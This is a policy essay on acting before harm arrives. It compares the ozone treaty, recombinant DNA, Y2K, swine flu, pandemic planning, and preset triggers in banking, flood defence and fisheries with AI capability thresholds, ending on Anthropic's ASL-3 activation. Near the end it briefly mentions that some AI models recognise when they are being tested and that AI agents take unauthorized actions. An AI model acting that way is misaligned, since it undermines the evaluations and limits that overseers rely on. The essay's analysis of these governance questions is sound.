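| Hansen and colleagues | Someone had called them false alarms | 4 of 88 met the definition |
| Mazur | They had been public controversies | 13 of 31 warnings proved wrong |
| Hammitt and colleagues | Random draw from published lists | No significant average difference between Europe and the United States |

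Mazur's 42 percent and Hansen and colleagues' 5 percent can both be right, since a government can ignore a false warning. Even if the 31 controversies had been a random sample, the true share of valid warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 74 percent. But these controversies were the ones that attracted attention, and most people never hear of a scare that dies quickly.

Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were more often right than those from government officials or campaigners. Heavy news coverage made no difference to how often warnings were right. These findings are of limited help in judging warnings about AI, because many come from employees of AI companies, who don't fit neatly into any of those groups. The pattern also has important exceptions, such as Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT as a writer rather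 than as a researcher at an institution.

A better study would start from warnings instead of outcomes. Researchers could list the warnings that appeared in scientific journals, newspapers and government files between, say, 1970 and 1990, and pick a few hundred at random. For each, they would record when it first became credible, whether and when regulators acted, what the response cost, and what scientists now think of the risk. The people judging the science should not know what regulators did. The study would then cover both real and absent risks, with and without regulatory action, including the warnings that officials were right to ignore.

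The work is feasible. With a small staff, Hammitt and colleagues took about a year to build their list and another to score the sample. Wiener and colleagues have begun studying a random subset of 30 risks in more depth. A precise estimate would be harder to get. If 10 of 100 sampled regulations proved to be false alarms, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 6 to 17 percent. A quicker first step would be to re-examine the 32 disputed cases on the list of 88, since scientists have had many more years to study them.

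Counting the errors would not be enough, because one missed warning about lead probably did more damage than many unnecessary labels on sweeteners. Researchers would also have to estimate the size of each loss, including the benefits people never received. Most of the risks in any such sample would be ordinary ones, such as a food additive or an unsafe machine. Very few would be dangers whose first clear demonstration could have been a catastrophe, so even a much larger sample would provide little evidence about how often warnings of that kind prove right.

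## What preparation before harm achieved: ozone, recombinant DNA, Y2K and pandemics

Five episodes in which people acted, or at least planned, before a harm arrived give more detail on why particular responses worked or failed than surveys of past warnings, which count regulators' errors. The questions to ask about each episode are what people knew, what they committed to, what happened, and what would have happened otherwise, which is usually the hardest to answer.

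### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them down and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy up to 10,000 molecules of ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. American consumers boycotted CFC spray cans in 1975, and the government later banned most of them. World emissions stopped growing until about 1983, when they began to rise again.

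When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, the theory of ozone loss was much stronger than the measurements. Albritton describes what scientists told the negotiators in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. If emissions grew by 3 percent a year, the world would lose about 10 percent of its ozone in less than 75 years. Freezing emissions would limit the average loss to about 2 percent, but places as far north as Oslo could still lose 7 percent, well outside the natural variation. Some satellite and ground readings appeared to show ozone already falling high in the stratosphere, but scientists couldn't agree on whether the decline was real, because the satellite's sensors drifted and volcanic dust could distort one set of ground readings.

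The negotiators didn't rely on the ozone hole either. In 1985 British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over Antarctica was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s, but nobody yet knew why. Benedick (2005), who was the chief US negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the models gave different, sometimes contradictory predictions each time scientists refined them. People now tend to remember the evidence as stronger than it was. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* describes the science as solid and little contested, which fits the years after 1988 much better than the period of the negotiations.

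The first cuts were modest. Countries agreed to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them to 80 percent of that by 1994 and 50 percent by 1999. Albritton thought the 80 percent step might achieve only a worldwide freeze, because some countries would stay out. Starting early was still valuable because CFCs last about a century in the atmosphere, so a small early cut could prevent more damage than a drastic later one. Governments also agreed to review the science in 1989 and reconsider the cuts in 1990, with further reviews at least every four years.

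In March 1988, soon after the treaty was signed, an international panel confirmed that ozone had thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. It also established that CFCs and related chemicals called halons were causing the collapse of ozone over Antarctica. Talbot writes in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that the treaty needed changes "with the ink still wet." The reviews gave governments a way to make those changes. The United Nations later published its expert panels' account of how each revision changed the expected levels of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine.

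| Year | What governments agreed | Outlook for chlorine and bromine |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A freeze, then a cut by half | Keep rising |
| 1990 | Complete phase-outs, and more chemicals covered | Rise much more slowly until about 2040, then possibly faster |
| 1992 | Earlier phase-outs, and still more chemicals covered | Peak and fall, but might rise again much later |
| 1995 | Limits on every controlled chemical, eventually in all countries | Peak and don't return to growth, if countries comply |

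The cuts that governments signed in 1987 would not have saved the ozone layer by themselves. Tightening them became easier once companies had substitutes to sell. According to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), the chemical company Du Pont had argued for years that alternatives were technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after the signing. Some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down. Production of ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 98 percent, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover around the middle of this century.

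A NASA team simulated a world without controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, with emissions growing by 3 percent a year. NASA Earth Observatory reports that the simulated world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. But this assumes that nobody would have reacted for almost 80 years, although proof arrived in March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed. A fairer comparison is with a world where governments refused to negotiate until that proof arrived. This would probably have delayed controls by a few years, since governments had needed from 1982 to 1985 to agree on an earlier treaty that required no cuts.

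The boycott and bans of the 1970s are better examples of precaution than the Montreal Protocol, because they slowed the build-up of chlorine during the decade scientists needed to find the damage. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the phase-out began long before the science was certain, but "long" is an exaggeration for the treaty itself.

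Waiting was also riskier than it looked. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled with no visible effect on ozone before the sudden collapse, and the computers that processed satellite data had rejected the low readings as errors. Farman, one of the three scientists who discovered the hole, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the problem had come into sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement."

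### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. No accident had happened, and nobody had data on how likely one was. Some biologists worried that gut bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus, for example, might infect laboratory workers and spread. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. The moratorium was voluntary, but researchers appear to have followed it.

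The pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on how to resume most of the work. They matched the precautions to each experiment's estimated danger. The safest experiments could be done in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed on hold. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into guidelines, which bound the researchers it funded but not private companies.

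The agency began to relax the guidelines within a few years, as tests suggested that the weakened bacteria rarely survived in the human gut. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Biologists have since carried out enormous numbers of recombinant DNA experiments, and none is known to have caused an epidemic.

People can therefore see roughly what would have happened without special precautions, which is rare. Most of the restricted experiments would probably have been harmless. In that sense the alarm was false, but responding to it held research back fairly little. Scientists lost months on some projects and longer on others, and their work under the guidelines helped to show which restrictions they could drop. The precautions were easy to remove because the scientists who had asked for them wanted to get on with their research.

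Critics object that this also gave the scientists too much control over which issues were considered. The organizers of Asilomar set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes to concentrate on laboratory accidents, which made agreement possible in a few days. But the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time, and later used genetic engineering in it. The guidelines dealt well with accidents, which the scientists knew how to contain, but left out deliberate misuse, which was the more serious danger.

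### Y2K

Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Engineers knew when this "Y2K" problem would occur and could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. Auditors who checked 100,000 British personal computers in 1998 found that a quarter could not handle the change. It was much harder to predict how failures would spread between interdependent systems, such as banking, telephones and power.

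*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste*. Congress limited the liability of companies that shared information about their readiness in good faith. Many organizations kept extra staff on duty over the New Year.

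When the date came, hundreds of things went wrong, but none caused serious disruption. Some credit card companies billed customers twice, emergency phone lines had problems in several places, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. Nobody knows the full number, because companies had no reason to report faults they could quietly fix. Official reports were also incomplete. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international tracking centre, although news services reported many in those countries.

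The main evidence on whether the Y2K effort was necessary comes from countries that did little. In September 1999, the Senate committee was particularly worried about China, Russia, Italy and several oil producers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Russia's defence ministry had decided to skip a certification process that involved checking every line of code because it had run out of time (Nextgov, 1999). Yet these countries also had few problems.

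Defenders of the spending have several replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that poorer countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. The Senate Special Committee added that late starters could use American software tools and experience, that multinational companies had made repairs around the world, and that many organizations had set their clocks back or prepared to work by hand.

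The argument about dependence on technology is more convincing for Russia than for Italy. Some of the other replies even support the sceptics' case, because if setting back a clock or keeping staff on hand was enough, richer countries could have used these cheap methods for more of their less important systems. But the late starters could copy tools only because others had already paid to develop them. Their experience suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but not that everyone could safely have waited.

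The estimated danger also fell before the deadline. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors built into machinery, would fail. Testing in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. The Senate committee still judged the whole effort justified, based on what it had learned in 1998 and early 1999. It is fair to judge a decision by what people knew at the time, but the earlier information can't justify money committed after the new tests.

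Nobody has settled how much of the money spent on Y2K was needed. Many of those who called the effort a success had helped to run it. One was the director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, who said that hard work had averted a crisis (USINFO, 2000). Slate found that no government, company or university had later investigated the question. According to the National Academies, the lack of widespread catastrophe led many people outside the computer industry to call Y2K a nonevent or a hoax, and this attitude doubtless discouraged research.

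Successful prevention can thus look like a false alarm, and people may lose interest before anyone finds out which it was. Better records of the faulty programs that engineers found and fixed would help, since each might otherwise have failed. A sample of them would show how many were dangerous rather than merely a nuisance. Organizations could also have deliberately left some unimportant systems unrepaired for comparison.

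### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 swine flu broke out among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) notes that nobody had seen the disease in humans since the 1920s. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. But they knew of no outbreak beyond the base, and almost every expert they consulted thought a pandemic was less likely than not.

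In March David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, sent his superiors a memo that gave them two weeks to decide. President Gerald Ford then announced that the government would try to vaccinate nearly everyone in the country. No pandemic came, but more than 40 million people were vaccinated between October and December 16, when officials suspended the programme. Some of them had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Later research estimated the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies more than 400 additional cases.

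The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, they accept that the government was bound to respond in some way. But in *Reflections*, their chapter on lessons, they criticize officials for never saying what would change their minds. Russell Alexander, one of the government's scientific advisers, had asked what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead, but nobody answered him.

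This left Ford with no reason to reconsider in July, although no second outbreak had occurred. In public he had named only one uncertainty, whether a pandemic would come, so he could not change course as long as officials told him that one was still possible and its probability unknown. Sencer was proud of having refused to put a number on the danger. Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred rough numbers, because experts who give different numbers have to explain why.

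They also think officials combined two decisions that should have been separate. The decision to make the vaccine was urgent because manufacturers needed to order eggs quickly, but the decision to inject it could wait. Sencer put both in one memo with one deadline, which made mass vaccination harder to refuse but left everyone from himself to the president only two weeks to think about it. The government could instead have made the vaccine and stored it until there was a second outbreak of a stated size. This would have preserved option value, because an injection can't be undone.

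Storing the vaccine would also have carried a risk. Leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. If they were too optimistic, people would have died because of the delay in a real pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg admit they have the advantage of hindsight, but think a plan with a trigger would have served the country well even if swine flu had returned.

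Another adviser, Reuel Stallones, told them that the committee had in effect reasoned from a table with four cells. A pandemic without a vaccination programme was the only cell in which public health suffered avoidable harm. A programme counted as good for public health whether it stopped a pandemic or no pandemic came. The table therefore included no harm from a false alarm, whether from side effects or lost trust.

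### Pandemic plans before Covid-19

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, published in July 2024, called this belief "dangerously mistaken." The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It treated the spread of a new virus as unstoppable, and so concentrated on coping with the consequences. Officials never properly tested the strategy, and in 2020 they abandoned it without having followed or adapted it.

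Preparing for influenza was sensible, since it had caused every pandemic that the planners of 1976 could learn from. But the strategy left the country without a system it could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected. Such a system would have been useful against many diseases, including Covid-19. Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, later said she regretted the reliance on an influenza plan, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

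The way ministers received and used scientific advice contributed to the failure. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific views and often failed to challenge them, while advisers lacked the freedom to disagree. The inquiry recommends a national exercise at least every three years, with published results, and outside experts to question the plans. It concludes that better preparation would have avoided some of the human and financial cost, but doesn't say how much.

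The United States had a plan that fitted COVID-19 better. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, National Security Council staff wrote a 69-page playbook, finished in 2016. It listed questions for officials to ask at each stage of an outbreak, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment, and it included new coronaviruses among the possible threats. The administration that took office in January 2017 did not follow the playbook in early 2020, and officials said that newer plans had replaced it. Nobody can know how many lives it would have saved, but it was a weak commitment because the next government was free to ignore it.

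South Korea had learned from a smaller disaster in 2015, when a traveller brought in Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which infected 186 people and killed 38. Officials at first refused to name the hospitals where it was spreading. Afterwards, South Korea strengthened officials' legal powers to trace contacts with phone and payment records, and created a fast route for approving tests in an emergency. In late January 2020, when the country had confirmed only four cases of Covid-19, officials asked companies to develop tests. They approved the first one about a week later.

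By the end of 2020, about 900 people had died of Covid-19 in South Korea, compared with more than 70,000 in the UK, which has a somewhat larger population. Preparation can't explain the whole difference, because the countries also differed in other ways, such as mask-wearing and how widely the virus had spread before anyone noticed. But the fast approval of tests came directly from the changes South Korea made after MERS. This is good evidence for preparing, though not for preparing before any harm has occurred, because South Korea acted on outcome data from a related disease that had killed few enough people for the country to learn from it.

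### How AI compares

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear weapons for lessons about AI, and concluded that a historical analogy can be useful even when the technologies are very different. It may lead people to an approach that nobody had considered, or away from one that failed. Differences matter more when someone uses an old success to predict a new one. The table compares the five episodes and AI on four features that affect how well preparation works.

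| | What people can undo | Speed of feedback | Who has to act | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone** | Rules, but not CFCs already in the air | Decades for the damage to show | About 15 manufacturers at first, and their governments | New chemicals within a few years |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Guidelines, but perhaps not an escaped organism | A few years of laboratory tests | A fairly small group of laboratories | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories |
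| **Y2K** | Most failures, within days | Immediate in tests; a fixed date for the rest | Millions of organizations, each with its own reason to act | Repaired programs or manual work |
| **Swine flu** | A stockpile, but not an injection | Weeks or months of watching for new cases | One national government, the states and a few manufacturers | A stored vaccine |
| **Covid-19** | Restrictions, but not widespread infection | Days or weeks, with many cases hidden | Every government and most of the public | Testing and tracing, where a system existed |
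| **AI** | Filters and access, but not published weights | Days or weeks for tests; much longer for effects on society | A few leading developers and many close behind | None that offers the same advantage as a more capable model |

The number of manufacturers comes from the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), and people disagree about whether AI also has so few producers. On a forum page kept by Dlal, one commenter describes ozone as an exceptionally easy problem because so few plants made CFCs and the substitutes were simple. Another replies that only a handful of companies, all in one country, develop frontier models. That is fair about the most advanced models, but a treaty that covered only those companies would soon miss dangerous abilities in freely downloadable models.

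A larger difference between ozone and AI is that CFC makers could sell another chemical for the same refrigerators, while a company that gives up a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell. Substitutes also changed which companies wanted regulation. Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy whom GESDA interviewed, argues that the leading CFC makers came to support limits because they could switch more easily than competitors in countries such as India and China. Critics now suspect AI companies of a similar motive. But the CFC makers' self-interest helped the ozone treaty succeed, so a commercial motive is not by itself a reason to reject a rule.

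*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also credits Montreal's success to clear scientific consensus and to financial help for developing countries, and argues that AI development, by comparison, moves faster, involves more varied actors and faces more immediate competition. The consensus was incomplete, since scientists in 1987 agreed on much of the theory but not on whether the damage had begun. Experts on loss of control over AI disagree about the theory as well. The financial help may be easier to copy. Countries that slow down could get access to safety research or to the benefits of advanced models, much as the ozone treaty's members paid for poorer countries to adopt new technology.

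Recombinant DNA resembles AI in other ways. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a study by Grace which found that in both cases people worried about fairly novel risks from a new technology and had to reason about them in complicated ways. Some of the first warnings also came from people doing the research. But the biotechnology industry barely existed in 1974, so a scientist who paused lost little more than time. The bacteria also changed little from year to year, so each safe experiment was some evidence about the next, which is much less true of successive AI models.

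*Governing the Unprecedented* argues that AI is moving too fast for policymakers to develop new instincts, whereas climate change moved slowly enough to allow it. This speed also makes policy reviews harder to schedule. The ozone treaty's members could review their limits every few years because chlorine built up slowly, but several generations of AI models might appear between such reviews. Reviewing a policy every few months would keep it current but give developers many more chances to loosen it. Frequent reviews are safest when the people who can change the limits would not profit from weakening them.

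## Triggers fixed in advance in banking, flood defence and fisheries

The ozone treaty's members met every few years to decide what to do next. Officials in banking, flood defence and fisheries have gone further by deciding in advance how they will respond to particular measurements. Some of these if-then commitments have been in place for decades, and a few were in place during a crisis.

### Failing banks

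American bank regulators once had wide discretion over how to deal with a weak bank, and usually preferred to work with it informally. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that about half of them neither rebuilt their capital nor fixed the underlying problems. In testimony that year, also titled *Bank Supervision*, GAO judged that regulators could and should have acted more forcefully in 37 of the 72 cases. GAO asked for a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action at set points, and Congress passed one that year under the name prompt corrective action.

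A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures them. The law sorts banks into five categories by capital and attaches duties to each. These were the main levels in 2011:

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 percent or more | 5 percent or more | Nothing |
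| Adequately capitalized | 8 percent or more | 4 percent or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8 percent | Below 4 percent | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6 percent | Below 3 percent | Regulators must add stronger measures, such as replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Not used | 2 percent or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

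A bank that falls short on a single ratio drops a category, however good its other ratios are.

The law was rarely needed for years, as the economy grew and bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to four in 2004. Many more banks got into trouble during the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a cost to the insurance fund, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 223 were still in trouble when the period ended, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had recovered.

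GAO's main explanation was that capital is a late sign of trouble. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 10, and borrowers stop repaying loans worth 8. The bank's capital stays at 10 percent of its assets until it records the loss. When it writes the loans off, capital falls to 2 out of 92, or 2.2 percent, and the bank drops at once from the top category almost to the bottom. Nearly half of the real banks that failed after setting off the trigger had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters, which left little time to carry out a plan. Another 25 banks failed without setting it off.

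Other signals came earlier. At the end of 2007, before most of the failures, bad loans made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1 percent at healthy ones. The banks that failed also held fewer assets they could sell quickly, and their lending was more concentrated, particularly in commercial property.

The law may still have done some good. Regulators told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and that the 90-day deadline gives potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which leads to higher bids. The deadline also helps state regulators close a bank despite pressure to leave it open. GAO found that the 25 banks that never set off the trigger lost about as much, relative to their size, as those that did, but both groups operated under the same law, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without it. The Federal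 Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, concluded that regulators had applied the rules appropriately and that the reliance on capital had limited what the rules could do.

The weakness remained after the crisis. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized shortly before it failed in March 2023, partly because its official capital left out large losses on bonds it had not yet sold. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day.

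### The Thames Barrier

Since the early 1980s, London has closed a barrier across the Thames when a dangerous tide approaches. Rising seas will eventually make the barrier inadequate, but nobody knows exactly when. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan for improving or replacing it, assumes 90 centimetres of sea level rise by 2100 but can adapt to as much as 2.7 metres. Building for the worst case immediately would have been expensive, harmed wildlife, and might have proved unnecessary.

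The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) lists ten indicators for officials to monitor, including sea level, the height of storm tides, river flows, the condition of the flood walls, how often the Thames Barrier closes, and how much people have built on the flood plain. Some have numerical thresholds, which Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) sets out. For example, a new or improved barrier must be ready before the water level with a 0.1 percent chance of occurring in any year exceeds 6.5 metres at the barrier. Engineers must raise the walls upstream before the barrier has to close more than 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance.

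Building has to start well before the indicator reaches its threshold. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) explains how the planners work backwards from that threshold. They estimate when the indicator will reach it, then subtract the time needed to plan and build the response and a further margin for uncertainty. The result is the decision point, the latest date at which officials can safely commit to the work.

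If the water rises at a steady rate *r*, the threshold is *H*, the response takes *L* years and the margin is *m* years, officials should decide when the water reaches

*H* − *r*(*L* + *m*).

Suppose the threshold is 60 centimetres above today's level, the work takes 30 years and the safety margin is five years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, officials should decide when it has risen 25 centimetres, which will be in 25 years. If it rises by 1.5 centimetres a year, they should decide at 7.5 centimetres, which will be in five years. The buffer has to be larger when the danger approaches faster, so a fixed buffer is safe only while the rate stays roughly the same.

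Officials check the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten, or sooner if something important changes. New forecasts can change the deadlines but not the required heights. The first full update, described in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, changed several deadlines. The deadline for raising upstream walls moved forward from 2065 to 2050 because of new forecasts of barrier closures. These forecasts came from simulating many possible combinations of sea level, tides and storms, as Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*.

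The planners also moved the date for choosing a future barrier from 2050 to 2040, because they now expected the work to take longer. The barrier still has to be working by 2070. The 2012 plan allowed 20 years for approval, design and construction, but the existing barrier and the defences around it had taken about 30 years after the floods of 1953. GIZ (2024), the German development agency, estimates that a major change takes 20 to 30 years. The planners also raised their estimate of the planning time for downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15.

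A drawback of waiting until 2040 is that officials need rights to the land for every option until they choose one, in an area where land is in great demand, as the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains.

The dates may still be too late. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to РИА Новости's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026). Unnamed officials said that frequent use had worn it out faster than expected and interfered with repairs. They expected 50 closures a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the walls to reduce closures. If they are right and a replacement takes 30 years, the decision point falls between 2020 and 2030 and may already have passed. Thames Estuary 2100 is a good model of how to place a trigger,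 but its most expensive decision has not been made, and nobody knows whether a government will make it on time.

### Catch limits

Fisheries managers use triggers far more often. A harvest control rule is a formula that sets a catch limit based on an estimate of how many fish are left. Under a rule for many bottom-dwelling fish off the American Pacific coast, managers reduce the catch limit once a stock falls below 40 percent of its estimated unfished size, and allow no fishing of that stock at 10 percent.

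A rule fixed in advance stopped a valuable fishery in Alaska. After a marine heatwave, the Pacific cod stock in the Gulf of Alaska fell below 20 percent of its unfished level, and managers closed the main federal fishery for 2020. It reopened the next year with a small quota. The closure protected the remaining fish but did not address the warm water that had killed the others.

The best comparative evidence comes from a 2021 study by Michael Melnychuk and colleagues, who compiled the management histories of 288 fisheries around the world. They found that harvest control rules helped to reduce overfishing and rebuild stocks. Formal plans for rebuilding depleted stocks had a larger effect, and the benefits grew as managers combined more measures. An earlier global comparison, led by Ray Hilborn, found that fishing pressure was about three times as high in places with little management as in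 places with intensive management, and that fish were about half as abundant.

Neither result isolates the effect of the rules. Countries that adopt such rules also tend to have better surveys, more inspectors and more money. Melnychuk's team reduced this problem by following each stock over time, but they could study only fisheries where scientists estimate the number of fish, and those are probably better run than most.

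Ministers have often set catch limits higher than the formula allowed. By the late 1980s Canada's policy was to catch about a fifth of its northern cod each year. In 1989 scientists realized they had greatly overestimated the stock, and the policy now implied a limit of about 125,000 tonnes. The government feared job losses in Newfoundland and set the limit at 235,000. In 1992 it had to close the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. In late 2002 scientists advised European ministers to stop fishing for North Sea cod. The ministers cut the quota by almost half but kept the fishery open. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues later calculated that from 2001 to 2015, European ministers set catch limits an average of 20 percent above the scientific advice.

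### Designing a trigger

Earlier signals give officials more time to act but cause more false alarms, so they work best with a mild response that can be reversed. In GAO's analysis, a typical bank had about a 2.8 percent chance of failing within a year. If its bad loans were one standard deviation higher (a large but not extraordinary difference), the chance rose to 7.8 percent. Closing every bank with that level of bad loans would be a mistake about 92 times in 100. Making those banks stop paying dividends and raise more capital would do much less damage when the alarm was false, and might save some of the banks that would otherwise fail.

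GAO recommended that regulators consider adding early triggers to those based on capital, and the regulators generally agreed. Of the 29 specialists GAO had surveyed, 23 wanted to change the law. They warned that success would depend on the details of any new trigger.

The Thames plan guards against false alarms differently, by applying its threshold to the average number of closures per year. According to the Financial Times, the barrier closed 50 times in the stormy winter of 2013–14. That is as many closures as the threshold allows, but one bad winter isn't enough to trigger action. The drawback is that an average also takes longer to reflect a real change. The Pacific fishing rule deals with doubtful measurements by reducing the catch gradually, so a slight error in the estimated number of fish makes the limit only slightly wrong. Under a rule that allowed either full fishing or none,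 the same error could close a healthy fishery or leave a failing one open.

Better signals help little if officials can ignore them. Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010, regulators had put more than four fifths on a watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Regulators had legal powers to act on problems other than low capital, but in many cases they did nothing, or acted only days before the bank failed or set off the capital trigger. The Canadian and European ministers also had the warnings they needed.

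Some discretion is still useful because no formula covers every case. Under prompt corrective action, regulators who find a bank operating unsafely can treat it as if it were in a lower capital category. This kind of discretion can only make the response stricter, so nobody can use it to justify delay. Discretion to relax the response is riskier, particularly when the person who has it will face angry fishers or shareholders immediately and the harm will come years later.

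It also matters who takes the measurement. Banks report their own capital every quarter, and visiting examiners check it. Canadian scientists relied partly on the catches of commercial boats, which stayed high while the northern cod declined because the remaining fish gathered in dense groups that crews could still find. Outside scientists helped the agency with the Thames review, and the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) reported that the sea was rising faster than ever before. Measurements also have to continue. American officials cancelled their Bering Sea survey in 2020 because of the pandemic, and crews fished for snow crab that winter under a quota based on older data. The 2021 survey found that the stock had collapsed.

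### What does not carry over to AI

People agree on what a cod is, even when they dispute how many there are, but they don't agree on what counts as an AI model's ability to help a novice make a weapon. Developers infer that ability from test scores, and they have to replace the tests as models become too capable for them. Scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore not be comparable, whereas the tide gauges of the Thames have measured the same thing for more than a century. Some models can also recognize when they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring fish stocks or tides.

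GAO could work out which signals came early because 295 banks failed in less than five years. It compared them with banks that survived and calculated how much each signal raised the chance of failure. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes because none have happened. A developer can choose an indicator that seems likely to give early warning, such as a model's success at a difficult laboratory step, but can't yet calculate how often it would miss a real danger or cause a false alarm. Smaller incidents, such as unauthorized actions by AI agents, may eventually be common enough for this kind of analysis if companies report them consistently.

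Working backwards from the response time is also harder, because it requires a forecast of when AI will reach the threshold. Suppose a company needs 18 months to secure its model weights against a skilled thief, and forecasters think a dangerous capability could appear in anything from six months to five years. The latest date the company could start and still be ready is then somewhere between a year ago and three and a half years from now. Checking the indicators more often won't narrow this range much if progress comes in jumps.

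The company has a fairly good idea of how long the security work will take, since it has done similar work before. If the danger could plausibly arrive before the work would be finished, the company should start now rather than wait for a trigger. Triggers are better suited to responses that take effect within days, such as withholding a model or restricting who can use it.

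## Whether AI capability thresholds can be read in time

A company can withhold a model within days, but it first has to recognize that the model has reached a capability threshold. Since May 2025, several developers have had models close to their published thresholds. Their tests often could neither confirm nor rule out that a model had crossed one.

### The first activation, May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model had reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. For Claude Opus 4, the relevant threshold was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

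Anthropic had ruled this out for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but couldn't rule it out for Opus 4. In one small trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. For Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that came out the same day, the ratio was about 1.7, and Anthropic released it under the ordinary safeguards. Acquiring a weapon takes much more than a good plan, so the trial gave Anthropic a reason for doubt but did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

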